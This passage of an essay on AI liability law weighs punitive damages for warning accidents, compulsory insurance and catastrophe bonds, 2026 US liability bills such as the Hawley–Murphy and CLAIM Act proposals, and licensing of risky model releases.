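In our example, no court could collect $800 billion of the harm, and 1 per cent of that is $8 billion. If the same fault also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor accident, a court could charge $80 billion for that accident. The company could pay this, and its total expected cost would rise to about $10 billion, which matches the expected harm, so it would fix the fault or abandon the release. If the minor accident had only a 1 per cent chance, the court would have to charge $800 billion but could collect at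 most $200 billion. The total expected cost would be about $4 billion, so the company would go ahead.

Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly when companies expect few warning accidents, and that he knows of no politically realistic policy that clearly would work. He also warns that companies might eliminate the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore allow the extra damages only if the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This condition is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

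American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Legislatures can also set the rule before companies make their decisions, whereas judges must wait for a case to reach them. If AI advances very quickly, the early cases might not finish in time to influence anyone.

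### Compulsory insurance

If the law required our company to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be about $10 billion, and the company would drop the release. Insurance makes the company pay for the whole risk in advance, while it still has money. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models, so that a company would also have to persuade a cautious insurer before training or releasing one.

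Shavell thought that compulsory insurance would make companies more careful only if insurers could see how careful they were. An electricity company worth $200 million might make fewer safety inspections if the law forced it to buy $1 billion of cover, because it would no longer have its own money at stake. An AI company's insurer would have to judge things like how closely staff watch their AI agents, which is hard for outsiders to observe.

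Insurers also cannot cover a loss this large. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, explain that insurers have no long record of AI disasters to base prices on, and that one disaster could cost more than any insurer owns. The paper suggests catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Part of the interest each company paid would depend on an independent index of its safety.

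Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want interest of 10 to 14 per cent. If five large AI companies each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, and it is much less than our company could pay alone. The bonds would be more useful for the safety index and the audits behind it than for the money.

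Requiring insurance could also stop useful work. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively forbidden. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that financial requirements can shut out firms with few assets. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but has expected losses of only $100,000. The owner might be willing to pay $100,000 to operate it, but would have to close it if the law required $2 million in assets and the owner had less.

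Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could make insuring people against injury much more expensive, and so harm the people it is meant to protect. The objection is strongest for everyday injuries, which victims' own policies often cover, and weaker for a catastrophe that few ordinary policies could pay for.

One answer to these critics is to make the rules depend on the danger. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, an Oxford report, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses, but suggests considering looser rules for technologies that prove safer, perhaps including self-driving cars.

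### What American lawmakers have proposed

American lawmakers and campaigners drafted several schemes in 2026, and they differ mainly in whether a company pays before or after a disaster.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has drafted a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

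Congresswoman Lori Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

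| Proposal | What triggers a penalty | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Model bill for states | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or serious disruption of vital infrastructure | Large AI developers and those who manage them |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by an AI agent | Developers and operators, who could also face criminal charges |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm to a third party | Developers |
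| Great American AI Act draft | Breaking a safety duty | Large developers |

The model bill would hold every large developer that contributed to a model responsible for the whole loss, which would give victims more money to claim. Weil thinks this would increase the amount they could collect less than tenfold. The bill would also make a company that publishes weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, although copies of the weights last indefinitely. Its thresholds are so high that an accident killing 40 people might not meet them, so the bill would not impose liability for near misses.

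Only the Great American AI Act draft would penalise a company before any harm, which suits irreversible decisions better than a penalty afterwards. In September, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were discussing a related idea, under which the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company could still take a risk that its published plan allowed. Shavell made the general point that safety rules do not charge a company for the risk that remains after it has obeyed them.

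The Hawley–Murphy bill adds the threat of criminal punishment. Shavell saw this as a remedy for companies that cannot pay, because a director can fear prison whatever the company is worth. But prison is expensive for the public, and the threat works only if prosecutors can identify who actually made the decision. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

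The model bill appears to make managers personally liable as well, because it covers anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over its models. It exempts passive investors and directors without that authority. It also cancels contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its customers or suppliers. But it does not seem to stop a company from reimbursing its own chief executive. If companies did so, personal liability would deter managers about as little as it deters federal officials whose employer pays their damages.

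### Permission beforehand

If punishment cannot reliably prevent an irreversible decision, governments could require permission for it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan separately defends negligence law, with qualifications, for a period when rules made in advance are weak. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He thinks liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. It also lets the company, which knows its own models best, decide how to reduce those risks.

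Weil's argument is good when the company can pay. When it cannot, a regulator has an advantage, because it can correct a mistaken refusal. If it wrongly blocks our company's model, the company loses some of its $5 billion while it gathers evidence and applies again, but nobody can correct a mistaken decision to let the company publish the weights. The regulator doesn't need to know the exact risk, since the expected harm exceeds the gain at any probability above 0.5 per cent.

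Delay can also do lasting damage if a less careful rival gets ahead. Liability does not solve this either. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that one laboratory's progress may push others to hurry, and that courts could not sensibly make the first laboratory pay for what the others did.

A regulator might also refuse too much, or use its power to favour some companies, and the secrecy of the American testing framework makes this hard to rule out. One way to reduce the danger is to require permission only for the largest risks. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed letting the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic would be subject to this rule, so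 it has an interest in a high threshold, but even this threshold would cover our company's model.
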